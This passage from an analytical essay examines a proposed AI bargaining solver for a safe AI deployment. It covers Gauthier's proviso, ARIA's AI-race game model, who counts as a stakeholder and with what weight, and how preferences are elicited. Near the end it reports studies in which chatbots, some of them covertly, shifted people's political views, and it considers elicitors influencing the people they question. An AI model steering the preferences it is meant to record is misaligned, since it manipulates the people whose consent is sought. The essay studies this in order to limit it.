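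He therefore requires the parties to satisfy a proviso before they bargain. A party may not improve its position through interaction that leaves another worse off than if the first party had been absent. Any advantage gained by breaking this rule doesn't count towards a party's fallback. If A threatens B, the solver has to work out what B would have had without A. In the example that is 0, so the fallback returns to (0, 0) and the bargain to Q.

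Under the proviso, the fallback depends on the cause of a catastrophe as well as its size. If A and B are endangering each other by racing, each would have been safe without the other, so the fallback is again (0, 0). If the danger comes from a laboratory that neither owns, or from an asteroid, the fallback stays at (−100, −100). The Nash solution would give B 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, although B would be in the same danger in both. The difference is smaller under Gauthier's own bargaining principle, which agrees with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when there are two parties and would give B 3.08 in the first case and 2.08 in the second.

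The proviso would be difficult to apply to a real AI race. A world model might estimate the danger, but applying the proviso also requires knowing what Brazil, for example, would have had if the United States and China had not existed, and no scientific theory covers that. The proviso also permits some harm. Gauthier discusses people who live upstream and dump waste that kills the fish of those below. He thinks the upstream people do not break the proviso before the two groups have any dealings, because they gain nothing from the others' presence and would have dumped the waste anyway. A company that endangers the world as a side effect of seeking profit could make the same excuse, but not once it used the danger to get better terms, because it would then be profiting from other people's fear.

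### Is agreement under a forecast of catastrophe free?

Danger does not always invalidate consent. A defender of the solver might worry that stakeholders whose only alternative is a catastrophe have no more consented than someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint. But a patient with gangrene who agrees to lose a leg has no tolerable alternative either, and the surgeon may still rely on her agreement. If threats from nature invalidated consent, the people who most needed help would be unable to consent to it.

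Unlike the surgeon, the robber created the danger in order to profit from it. A surgeon who had poisoned the patient and then offered to sell her the antidote would be no better. Many of those who might propose a bargain over AI stand somewhere between these two surgeons. Dalrymple wants the coalition to include decision-makers who might otherwise race, so some of its members would have helped to cause the danger that makes everyone else want a deal. They are more like a careless driver who knocks someone down and offers to take him to hospital. The injured man can validly accept the lift, but the driver should not charge him for it.

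Maritime law has long treated rescue and its price separately. In an English case decided in 1903, the master of the *Port Caledonia* had called a tug because his ship was dragging its anchor towards another vessel. The tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master agreed. The judge set the price aside as inequitable and awarded £200, but he did not suggest that the tug should have left the ship alone or that it had towed her without permission. Under the International Convention on Salvage of 1989, courts may still annul or change a contract signed under the influence of danger if its terms are unfair. The tug's crew had not caused the danger, but that alone did not entitle them to whatever the ship's master would pay.

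The distinction fits the example well. P, Q and R would all rescue A and B from the catastrophe. B's fear of it is a good reason for B to accept whichever policy is on offer, and perhaps even a reason to deploy one before B has had time to answer, but it is not a reason to choose P over Q. The extra 6 that P gives A is like the tug's extra £800, because B would concede it under pressure even though the rescue doesn't require it.

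A stakeholder in Dalrymple's plan would also have to rely on a forecast of the danger from a world model that the coalition had commissioned. By contrast, the patient can ask another doctor whether her leg is really gangrenous, and the ship's master could see the other vessel. This reliance is a problem because a more alarming forecast makes more policies look acceptable. Independent modellers with access to the same data could reduce the problem, as could a rule barring parties who gain from a bleak fallback from estimating it.

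### ARIA's model of the race

Whether a coalition forms at all also depends on what the parties believe about the fallback. An appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) describes a simple game in which two players each choose between a safe design and the mainstream approach. The safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the period of acute risk is over. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned is worth 1.

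The other numbers are assumptions. A mainstream system has a 50 per cent chance of causing an accident, and a safe design has a 0.6 per cent chance. ARIA calls the 50 per cent figure "minimally confident" and does not present it as an estimate from evidence. A player who chooses the safe design against a mainstream rival has a 5 per cent chance of winning, and two players who make the same choice have equal chances. A player who loses to an aligned mainstream system gets 10 per cent of what the winner gets, while one who loses to a safe design gets at least 99 per cent, because ARIA assumes that a safe system would serve many parties.

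The safe design also earns only a fraction α₀ of the mainstream returns for T years, and then matches them. With an annual discount factor γ, it keeps a fraction α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ of the total value. ARIA discounts at 5.33 per cent a year, the American federal funds rate at the time. In its hopeful scenario, T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9 per cent, so α is about 66 per cent. A player's expected payoffs are then as follows.

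| | The other player chooses safe | The other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| The player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| The player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51, for example, comes mostly from multiplying a 95 per cent chance of winning the race by a 50 per cent chance of avoiding an accident. The game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to race if the other races, so mutual cooperation and mutual racing are both stable. On these figures, a player should choose the safe design only if it is at least 57 per cent confident that the other will too, because being the only one to hold back is the worst result.

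Less favourable beliefs change the kind of game. If α falls below about 51 per cent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other player does, although both would still prefer mutual restraint to a race. Below about 28 per cent, both prefer the race, and ARIA calls the result a deadlock. Dalrymple's updated thesis places the perceptions of the time in the deadlock, because safe AI was expected to take 30 years and offer 3 per cent of the economic value in the meantime. A successful programme would change these perceptions to 13 years and 6 per cent, just inside the stag hunt. On this account, the programme needed to persuade the players that the safe path was short and the alternative was bad, but did not need to change their goals.

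The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. If the rest of the hopeful scenario is unchanged, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when players think a mainstream accident is less than about 34 per cent likely, or when they discount the future at 10 per cent a year. Analysts also disagree about the race's structure. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* gives one answer in its title, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* rejects. The latter uses nuclear weapons to show how closely related the two games can be. If building a weapon costs 1 and lets a country take 2 from an unarmed rival, both countries will build, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the later decision whether to use the weapons can be a stag hunt.

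The assumption about the loser's 99 per cent matters most for premise 3. It requires the parties to have already found a way to share the benefits of a safe system almost equally, which is the job Dalrymple gave to the bargaining solver. If the loser kept less than about half of what the winner got, the hopeful scenario would also become a prisoner's dilemma. Yet when both players race, their fallback is 0.28 each, and half of the possible outcomes are accidents. A solver that started from forecasts like these could select a policy as lopsided as P, and players who expected that would have less reason to cooperate. The game also has only two players, so a country without an AI project has no choice to make, and its fallback depends entirely on what those two decide.

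## Who counts as a stakeholder, and with what weight

People in countries without an AI project would also have to live with whatever the coalition deployed. Whether they belong in the bargain falls under premise 4, that everyone whose agreement matters is a stakeholder or has a proper representative. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie listed countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations and people from the future as possible stakeholders, without choosing among them. Dalrymple also leaves the choice open, with the caveat that someone must say who gets high bargaining power.

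These groups overlap. A Catholic engineer in Brazil could be represented by her country, her church, her employer and her generation, while an unemployed neighbour with no religion would be represented only by his country and generation. If each group had an equal voice, people who belonged to more groups would have more influence. Her church and her employer might also want opposite things, and the designers would have to decide which of them represents her.

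### Affected, subjected or needed

Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a decision the boundary problem. One answer, the all-affected principle, gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects. It goes back to a maxim of Roman law that all must approve what touches all, cited in *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017). *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) shows the principle's appeal with an imaginary referendum in which United States citizens vote on whether the fallout from a planned nuclear test should land on them or on Mexicans. They choose Mexico, in a vote open to every citizen but not to the people whom the fallout would kill.

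Another answer, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone the decision-makers claim authority over. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, finds it in Olympe de Gouges's argument during the French Revolution that if women had a right to mount the scaffold, they should also have a right to enter the legislature. This test would not give the Mexicans a say, because American law does not claim to govern them.

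The number of people an AI system subjects depends on what it does. A system that only supplied clean water would give no orders and might subject nobody. But Dalrymple wants to end the acute risk period, which probably means stopping people anywhere from building a catastrophic AI. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter on the boundary problem, points out that a law against theft subjects even people who would never steal. By that standard, a system enforcing a worldwide ban on catastrophic AI would subject everyone on Earth, so the two principles include nearly the same people here.

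Dalrymple's 2022 post points to a different test, which is whether the plan needs a party in order to succeed. The coalition that has to benefit is "implementation-adequate", meaning it can carry out the plan, which takes chips, engineers, money and perhaps the means to restrain rivals. If an earthquake destroyed a member country's chip factories, the coalition might no longer need that country, although its people would have as much at stake as before. The test therefore measures a party's power rather than its moral standing. A policy could benefit every member of the coalition and still harm everyone else.

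Dalrymple used the phrase to describe when the plan would be feasible, and may not have meant it to define a stakeholder. But under the post's plan, the founding coalition also decides how long the system runs, which matters to everybody, and the post does not specify whom the "human representatives" who settle the agenda represent. In 2023 he expected different AI laboratories to be good at building different components, and thought this would suit an organisation like the International Space Station, with many companies and countries taking part. Contributors would be the natural members of such an organisation.

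Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, do nearly the opposite. They count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, but leave out the company that controls it because that company already decides what the system will be like. The best argument for the coalition is that nothing will happen unless the parties it needs join. That is a reason to offer those parties enough to join, but it does not allow them to agree on behalf of anyone else.

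### Goodin's circle

The all-affected principle is circular, as Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* in 2007. Suppose an AI system can dredge a river in one country or build a sea wall in another, but not both. Dredging would affect only the people along the river, and the wall would affect only the people on the coast. If only the people affected may vote, nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. Including everyone affected by any option on the agenda doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to set the agenda, and a different agenda would affect different people.

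Goodin's solution is to include everyone the decision might affect. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) extends this to "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". Goodin accepted in 2007 that the ideal would "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", and admitted that this was impractical. It also seems absurd for a school curriculum in Texas, but is much less absurd for a system that could act anywhere on Earth for years, since any resources it uses in one place could have gone to any other.

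Lagerspetz objects that a principle that includes everyone no longer helps to draw boundaries. He also thinks that including too many people can be as bad as including too few. If a decision matters to a thousand people and a million others may vote on it, the outsiders can outvote the thousand. Goodin replies that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out, but Lagerspetz expects many of them to vote on prejudice or trivial interests.

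A bargaining formula can make this worse. In the earlier example, A and B settle on policy Q, worth 6 to A and 4 to B. Suppose a third party, C, joins, who gains 0.002 from R, 0.001 from Q and nothing from P. The Nash solution then includes a 12 per cent chance of R, which lowers A's expected utility to 5.28. The result would be the same if C's gains were a thousand times larger, because the formula ignores the units of each party's utility, and so it can give a busybody as much weight as someone whose life depends on the outcome.

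Arrhenius defends the all-affected principle as an ideal for judging institutions, so it doesn't have to work as a practical rule for deciding who gets a vote. *Who Should Decide?* suggests that the principle often bears on *how* someone should decide, not on *who* should decide. When a woman chooses whom to marry, her rejected suitors may be deeply affected, and perhaps she should consider their feelings, but they have no right to a vote. A solver is well suited to taking interests into account, since it could do so for billions of people without any of them taking part. But premise 4 concerns people whose *agreement* matters, and counting someone's interests does not give her a say in the decision.

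### Counting the parties divides the gains

Once the designers have settled whose interests to include, they still have to decide how many parties these people make up. If three parties divide one unit of some resource, value only their own shares and get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution gives each of them a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one, there are only two parties and each gets a half, so the merged pair's combined share falls from two thirds to a half and the other party gains a sixth.

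Economists call this Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox. It follows from the product that the Nash solution maximises. If the partners split a joint share s equally, the product for three separate parties is (s/2)² × (1 − s), which is largest when s is 2/3. After the merger, the product is s × (1 − s), which is largest when s is 1/2. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues treat a coalition as an "institutional player" with its own preferences. They find that merging never benefits the partners when nothing can happen without everyone's agreement, but can benefit them when smaller groups can achieve something by themselves.

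The paradox also works in reverse. A federation facing a single rival would get half the resource as one party, but 50/51 of it if it registered its fifty provinces separately. Designers who treated each stakeholder as one party would therefore encourage groups to register as many separate stakeholders.

Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, traces the loss from bargaining as a group to the number of chances the group has to make proposals. In his model, a coalition's chance of having its proposal put to the others is proportional to its size. In his example, two people can bargain jointly against a third. Each gets 1.135 by bargaining alone, 1.125 if they merge and have only one chance to propose between them, and 1.167 if they merge and keep both chances. However, a coalition may then gain by recruiting members who add nothing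 to what it can do.

A more direct remedy is to give each party a weight. The weighted Nash solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × …,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. When the parties divide one unit with a fallback of zero, maximising this is the same as maximising w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + …, where x₁ and x₂ are their shares. Moving a tiny amount from party 1 to party 2 changes the total in proportion to w₂/x₂ − w₁/x₁. At the maximum this must be zero for every pair, so the shares are proportional to the weights. Since both add up to 1, each party's share *equals* its weight. A merged pair with a weight of 2/3 gets 2/3, and the paradox disappears, but whoever sets the weights has now divided the resource.

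With more complicated options, the weights still matter, though less evenly. If A's weight in the earlier example rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the bargain moves from Q to a lottery worth 8 to A and 2.67 to B. A also got 8 when it could earn 4 by going ahead alone. B needs a weight above 4/5 to get more than 4, because R would give B only one more unit than Q and would give A six fewer.

### States, people or chips

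The table shows three countries dividing one unit of benefit from an AI system under three common ways of setting weights.

| Country | Population | Share of the chips | Share with equal weights | Share by population | Share by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 million | 75% | 33% | 10% | 75% |
| Y | 30 million | 20% | 33% | 30% | 20% |
| Z | 60 million | 5% | 33% | 60% | 5% |

Equal weights follow the rule of the United Nations General Assembly, where each state has one vote. A resident of X then gets six times as much as a resident of Z, and Z could raise its share from a third to a half by splitting into two states. Population weights remove the incentive to split. They give the same result as treating all 100 million people as separate parties if everyone within a country wants the same thing and each country divides its share equally among its residents.

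Weights by contribution give a resident of X ninety times as much as a resident of Z. One could defend them as a reward for those who make the system possible, but they may count the same advantage twice. Suppose X could produce 0.4 units alone, and Y and Z could produce nothing. The weighted solution first gives X its 0.4, which already reflects the advantage of having chips, and then divides the other 0.6 by weight. With contribution weights, X ends up with 0.85, Y with 0.12 and Z with 0.03. With population weights, they get 0.46, 0.18 and 0.36. X still does better than it would alone, so a coalition can keep a powerful member without giving it a larger weight.

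Weights could also depend on how much each party has at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one. If votes are proportional to stakes, all three pass, and everyone wins on the issue they care about most. One objection they discuss is that rich people would gain votes because they own more. They reply that a billionaire's lost investment may matter less than a poor community's loss of a site central to its way of life, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it.

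Stake-based weights would also stop the Nash solution from favouring whoever has least to lose in a catastrophe. If each party's weight is proportional to its loss, the formula comes close to a plain sum of utilities. But somebody then has to compare one party's losses with another's, which the Nash solution was supposed to make unnecessary.

Angell and Huseby reject a rival proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions they care about. That scheme appeals to a sense of equality and works best when there are many separate decisions. If one policy governed most of life for decades, people would have little reason to save their votes for anything else, and the scheme would come close to one person, one vote.

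### Who could consent for whom

Some of the people a deployment affects can't take part, and others refuse to. A proxy might help by agreeing to things on their behalf or by explaining what they need. A lawyer with power of attorney can sign for her client because the client gave her that power. A marine biologist can explain what whales need, but she can't sign anything for them. Lagerspetz similarly argues that representation is a form of participation only if the people represented can authorise their representatives.

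People who don't exist yet can't authorise anyone to act for them. Goodin considers appointing guardians for them, but doubts that this would work for the distant future. Parents know their children and want them to do well, but a person has little reason to favour her own descendants three centuries from now over anyone else's. If each generation lasts 30 years and everyone has two children, she will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin gives 256, which is only eight doublings), and each of them will have 1,024 ancestors in her generation. He prefers a public commissioner who enforces duties already set out in law. The commissioner would speak for future people's interests but could not agree to anything on their behalf.

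Future people also create a problem for the formula, because the policy affects who will be born by changing when people meet and have children. The solver needs each party's utility without a deal, and a person who would never have existed without the deal has none. Entering zero doesn't help much. Suppose one policy leads to two future people who gain 4 each, and another to three who gain 2 each. The products are 16 and 8, so the first policy wins. If the modellers triple every number, which should change nothing, the products become 144 and 216, and the second policy wins. The ranking changes because the products have different numbers of factors.

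In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that we can't affect people several generations away, so leaving them out of our decisions doesn't violate the all-affected principle. If that is right, they have no claim to a vote, but nobody can defend a long deployment by saying that it makes them better off, either.

Children are an easier case. A surgeon may rely on a parent's consent to a child's operation as long as the operation is for the child's good. A parent could perhaps accept a deployment for a child in the same way, but a ten-year-old will be an adult within a decade, and the parent's consent can't reasonably bind her after that. If the policy lasts thirty years, somebody would have to ask for her own consent when she grows up. Goodin mentions a proposal to give parents extra votes for their children, and suspects that grandparents would use such votes more disinterestedly.

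Animals will never be able to authorise anyone to act for them. An owner who approves surgery on her dog exercises her own rights, not the dog's, so a proxy for animals could only represent their interests. If animals entered the bargain as parties, choosing their weight would be a serious problem, since farmed chickens alone outnumber people. Protecting animals through limits on the policy would avoid that choice, but someone would still have to decide how strict the limits should be.

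People who reject the whole project can speak for themselves, and no proxy can accept it for them. Their refusal can also leave the solver without a solution. If B thinks that having no AI system at all is worth 6, more than any of the three policies, the organisers could abandon the project, remove B from the list, or decide that she is wrong about the fallback and enter a lower number. The last two options would let the computation finish by disregarding someone who had refused. Listing her as a stakeholder doesn't turn her refusal into agreement, though whether it should stop the deployment is a question about vetoes.

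Even an invitation to vote may not bind someone to the result. In an example from *Who Should Decide?*, a neighbourhood holds a referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify its streets. A resident with no interest in the scheme doesn't vote, and the majority approves it. It seems wrong to say she must pay because she could have voted. If that is right, offering people a place in the bargain isn't enough to bind them to its result.

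Most commonly, a stakeholder is a group whose members disagree, as they do in countries, religions and companies. Suppose three countries have equal populations. In two of them, 51 per cent of people prefer P to R, while in the third everyone prefers R. If each country reports its majority's view, two of the three parties support P, but only 34 per cent of the people do. Averaging the utilities within each country would lose less information, but the dissenters would still have no separate voice. A trade union can consent for members who joined knowing it would negotiate for them, but a church that never asked its members about AI can't accept a policy for them, though it can report their interests and perhaps their beliefs.

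### Assemblies, parliaments and the choice of weights

Dalrymple's two suggestions for stakeholders with high bargaining power, citizens' assemblies and elected representatives, have opposite strengths. Voters choose their representatives and can remove them, so they do authorise them to act. But voters usually choose representatives to run a country, based on issues like taxes and hospitals, and few have ever been asked to license a global AI system. Many people also live under governments they had no chance to choose, and foreigners have given a parliament no authority to act for them, however strongly its decision affects them.

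Organisers usually choose a citizens' assembly by lot so that it resembles the population, and give its members time to hear experts and discuss the issue. This should make them better at judging a complicated policy than busy voters or politicians who need to be re-elected. An assembly could also draw its members from the whole world, which no parliament does. But resembling someone doesn't give a person the authority to agree for them. Ireland addressed this by treating its assembly's conclusions as advice. In 2017 an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and about two thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

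Either kind of body would still need a weight in the bargain. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that all stakeholders should count equally, because an AI system affects some much more than others. They argue that the weights should be set democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that nobody can override the public with technical arguments. This would clearly improve on letting engineers or the founding coalition choose the numbers. But they do not specify who would sit on the council, and the three countries in the table show how much depends on that.

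X does best with contribution weights, Y with equal weights and Z with population weights. Suppose they vote on each pair of methods. If every country has one vote, equal weights win, because X and Y prefer them to population weights and Y and Z prefer them to contribution weights. If votes follow population, Z has a majority and chooses population weights. If votes follow contribution, X has a majority and chooses contribution weights. In each case the council adopts the weights its founders gave it, so the vote only confirms the founders' choice.

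Frederick Whelan, whose work Arrhenius discusses, concluded from problems of this kind that democracy can't settle its own boundaries. Arrhenius replies that people can work out who should vote from their reason for valuing democracy. If they value it because everyone's life matters equally, they should begin with an equal vote for each person and depart from it only where some people have much more at stake. That starting point seems fair to me, but it rests on a moral argument about equality, which the designers would need to accept before any council met or any solver ran.

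X might refuse to join a council in which it held only a tenth of the votes. But even with the population weights that such a council would choose, X would get 0.46 units, more than the 0.4 it could produce alone, so its refusal would be a bid for a larger share.

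## How preferences are elicited and estimated inside a model

The examples so far assigned utilities to A and B. Real stakeholders don't supply a number for each policy, so somebody has to estimate the numbers from what people say or do. Premise 5 is that the solver estimates the stakeholders' preferences correctly.

### From a sentence to a number

Suppose a woman who lives beside a river tells an elicitor that she doesn't want the water to get any dirtier, even if that makes electricity more expensive. The world model has no variable for "dirtier", but it does have one for nitrate concentration, so the elicitor suggests a formal statement that the monthly average at the town bridge will not exceed this year's level for the next twenty years. She agrees that this sounds right, although she never mentioned nitrates, the bridge or twenty years. She may instead have meant that the AI system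 shouldn't make the river dirtier than it would otherwise have been, which is easier to meet if a farm upstream is expanding anyway.

This statement separates acceptable futures from unacceptable ones, but the solver also needs a measure of how strongly she prefers one future to another. Economists usually measure this by offering imaginary gambles. The elicitor gives a clean river with cheap electricity a utility of 1, and a dirty river with expensive electricity a utility of 0. It then offers her a choice between a clean river with expensive electricity for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and asks what chance of the best outcome would make the two options equally good to her. If she answers 80 per cent, a clean river with expensive electricity has a utility of 0.8. Suppose a similar question gives 0.3 for a dirty river with cheap electricity.

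The modellers then supply the chance of each outcome under two policies, G and H.

| Outcome | Her utility | Chance under G | Chance under H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean river, cheap electricity | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Clean river, expensive electricity | 0.8 | 0% | 90% |
| Dirty river, cheap electricity | 0.3 | 50% | 0% |
| Dirty river, expensive electricity | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| **Expected utility** | | **0.65** | **0.72** |

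The solver would record that she prefers H. If she had answered 70 per cent to the first gamble instead of 80, H would be worth only 0.63 and she would appear to prefer G. Few people can answer a question about an imaginary gamble that precisely. Gupta and colleagues point out that people may know clearly what result they want and still find it hard to put a number on other outcomes. The comparison depends just as much on the modellers' figures. If they raised the chance of a clean river under G from 50 to 60 per cent, the two policies would tie at 0.72.

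The gambles also change how her original statement is treated. It sounded like a condition that she wanted any policy to meet, but H has a 10 per cent chance of breaking it. Once the elicitor has turned the condition into a utility, the solver can trade it away for something else. She may be happy with that, or she may think that the elicitor never asked whether she would accept any trade-offs over the river.

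### Why Dalrymple chose conversation

An alternative is to infer what people want from how they behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and looks for goals that would make those actions sensible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has promoted a cooperative version, in which a machine starts out uncertain about a person's goals and learns them while working with her. In the comments on his 2022 post, Dalrymple acknowledges that his plan has much in common with Russell's, but he proposes to rely mainly on "linguistic dialogues that are grounded in a fully interpretable representation of preferences". "Grounded" here means that the elicitor ties what a person says to formal statements that she and others can inspect.

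Behaviour is hard to interpret. If the woman by the river buys the cheapest electricity, she may not care about pollution, she may be unable to afford anything else, or she may think that one household makes no difference. Philippe Mongin (2015) notes in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that what people decide is not necessarily what they prefer. Behaviour also gives little evidence of what people would prefer in situations that nobody has yet faced, such as living with a powerful AI system.

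Some experiments support using conversation to elicit preferences. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* tests a method in which a language model asks people open-ended questions about what they want. It reports that, for recommending content, moral reasoning and checking email addresses, the method gave more informative accounts of people's preferences than the instructions or examples they wrote themselves. These subjects are much smaller than the future of a river, but the result suggests that good questions can draw out things people would not have thought to mention.

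Dalrymple says his choice depends on a belief that getting through the present period does not require putting very much of human values into the system. That is plausible if the system needs only a list of catastrophes to avoid. The bargaining solver needs far more, because its inputs must include how much every policy is worth to every stakeholder, even when policies differ only in who benefits.

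People may also be unable to check the result. In the same comments, Dalrymple answers the objection that humans are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He hopes that the right concepts will make the statements surprisingly short, and he points out that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code. AI assistants could help, but he warns that reading a language model's explanation cannot replace understanding the statement itself. The comparison with Google is only partly reassuring. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and any competent colleague can find a mistake in it. But only the woman by the river can tell whether a statement about nitrates captures what she meant, and she may never have read a formal statement before.

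The design's main protection against this kind of mistake is its adversarial elicitors, which look for futures that fit the text but that people would reject. An elicitor might show her a future in which a dam has reduced the river to a trickle of very clean water. She would object, and the elicitor would add a minimum flow. The next future might keep the flow and the nitrate limit but include a pesticide that kills the fish. This is a good way to find omissions, because most people recognise a bad outcome more easily than they can write a rule against it. However, the search is limited to futures the world model can describe. If the modellers left out the smell of the water, nobody will discover that she cares about it. The search also relies on predictions of which futures she would reject, so it will miss any that she is wrongly predicted to like.

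### Predicting answers that nobody gave

Such guesses become more important as the number of stakeholders grows. Elicitors could not ask a billion people about thousands of possible futures, so they would have to predict most of the answers. Researchers have tested something similar with "digital twins". They give a language model information about a real person, ask it new questions, and compare its answers with that person's own.

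The idea of simulating particular people attracted wide attention in 2024, when a research team built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour AI interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) recounts that the team measured accuracy against how consistently the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. On a standard social survey, the interview-based simulations reached 83 per cent of the participants' own consistency, compared with 74 per cent for simulations that had only demographic facts. In economic games, which are closer to bargaining, the interview-based simulations reached 66 per cent.

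Later tests have been less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics and privacy to job applications. The researchers registered their outcomes and main measures in advance. A total of 1,784 people took part, and each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers scored accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by a sixth of the range and scores 0.833.

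| What the model had to work with | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 that the model achieved with no information about the person. The 500 answers did not improve accuracy significantly over 14 demographic facts. They did improve correlation, which measures how well the twins predicted who would give higher answers than whom, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

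Predictions for whole groups were also unreliable. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), about the error expected from asking eight or ten people chosen at random. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were less accurate for people with less education or income, and for those whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. The twins' answers were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the humans' answers, and rated online targeting as less intrusive. A bias in favour of technology is a particular problem in a program that estimates whether people would accept an AI system.

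Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained better results with data from a long-running German household survey. They built twins of 500 participants from up to 728 earlier answers each and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and the best correlation was 0.59, which accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation between people. Adding answers helped most on questions where a person disagreed with the most common view. One likely reason for the better results is that the test questions came from the same survey as the answers used to build the twins, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies. Questions about a powerful AI deployment would be new to everybody, so in that respect they would be closer to Peng and colleagues' test.

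The German study also shows that a summary can lose information. One participant answered "does not apply at all", the lowest of six points, to a question about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. A written summary of her answers reduced this to a statement that she does not get annoyed, which would fit the second-lowest point almost as well. Twins that had the original answers were more accurate than twins that had the summaries.

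None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, and predictions will probably improve. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a November study of personality questionnaires, warned that low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual. It found that many models' predictions stayed close to what they would have predicted for people in general.

In a bargain, that kind of error does the most harm to people who disagree with everyone else. Suppose most people rate a policy at 7 out of 10 and no deal at 4, while one objector rates the policy at 3 and no deal at 6. An estimate halfway between her views and the typical ones gives her 5 for each, so she appears indifferent when she would actually refuse. If the estimate moves any closer to the average, the solver will count her among those who gain.

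### When the elicitor changes the answer

Asking people directly avoids these errors, but the conversation may change what they think. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, champion debaters who had prepared for the task moved people by 8.3 points more, and AI by about 13 points more. In the first two experiments combined, 48 per cent of those who had opposed the policy supported it after talking to an AI. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

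A second experiment seems more reassuring. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

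The quiet version had so little effect largely because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics, 40 per cent of that group never saw basic income mentioned. An elicitor would not have this problem, because its purpose is to discuss the policies that people will bargain over. A closer comparison is a smaller test in the same study, in which Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced or a more positive account of it. The positive account moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

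These researchers told their chatbots to persuade. The designers of an honest elicitor would not do that, but the elicitor would still have to choose which futures to describe and how to word each question, so it could influence people unintentionally. In the river example, H wins only if the woman's answer to the first gamble is above about 72 per cent. She said 80, so a drop of about 8 points would change which policy she appears to prefer. Attitudes to a policy and answers about gambles are on different scales, but an error of that size seems plausible.

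Designers could reduce an elicitor's influence by making it reply more slowly and briefly. In the debating experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. The AI was more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching, but only as persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length. Designers could also test for influence by randomly assigning similar people to elicitors from different organisations. If the groups ended up with noticeably different preferences, some of the difference would have come from the elicitors.

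### Learning to want less

Even an elicitor that influenced nobody would record preferences already shaped by what had happened to people before the interview, including any adaptive preferences. The usual example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

The economist Amartya Sen described a more serious case. In a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Widows were generally more deprived, so Sen concluded that they had learned not to regard their poor health as worth complaining about.

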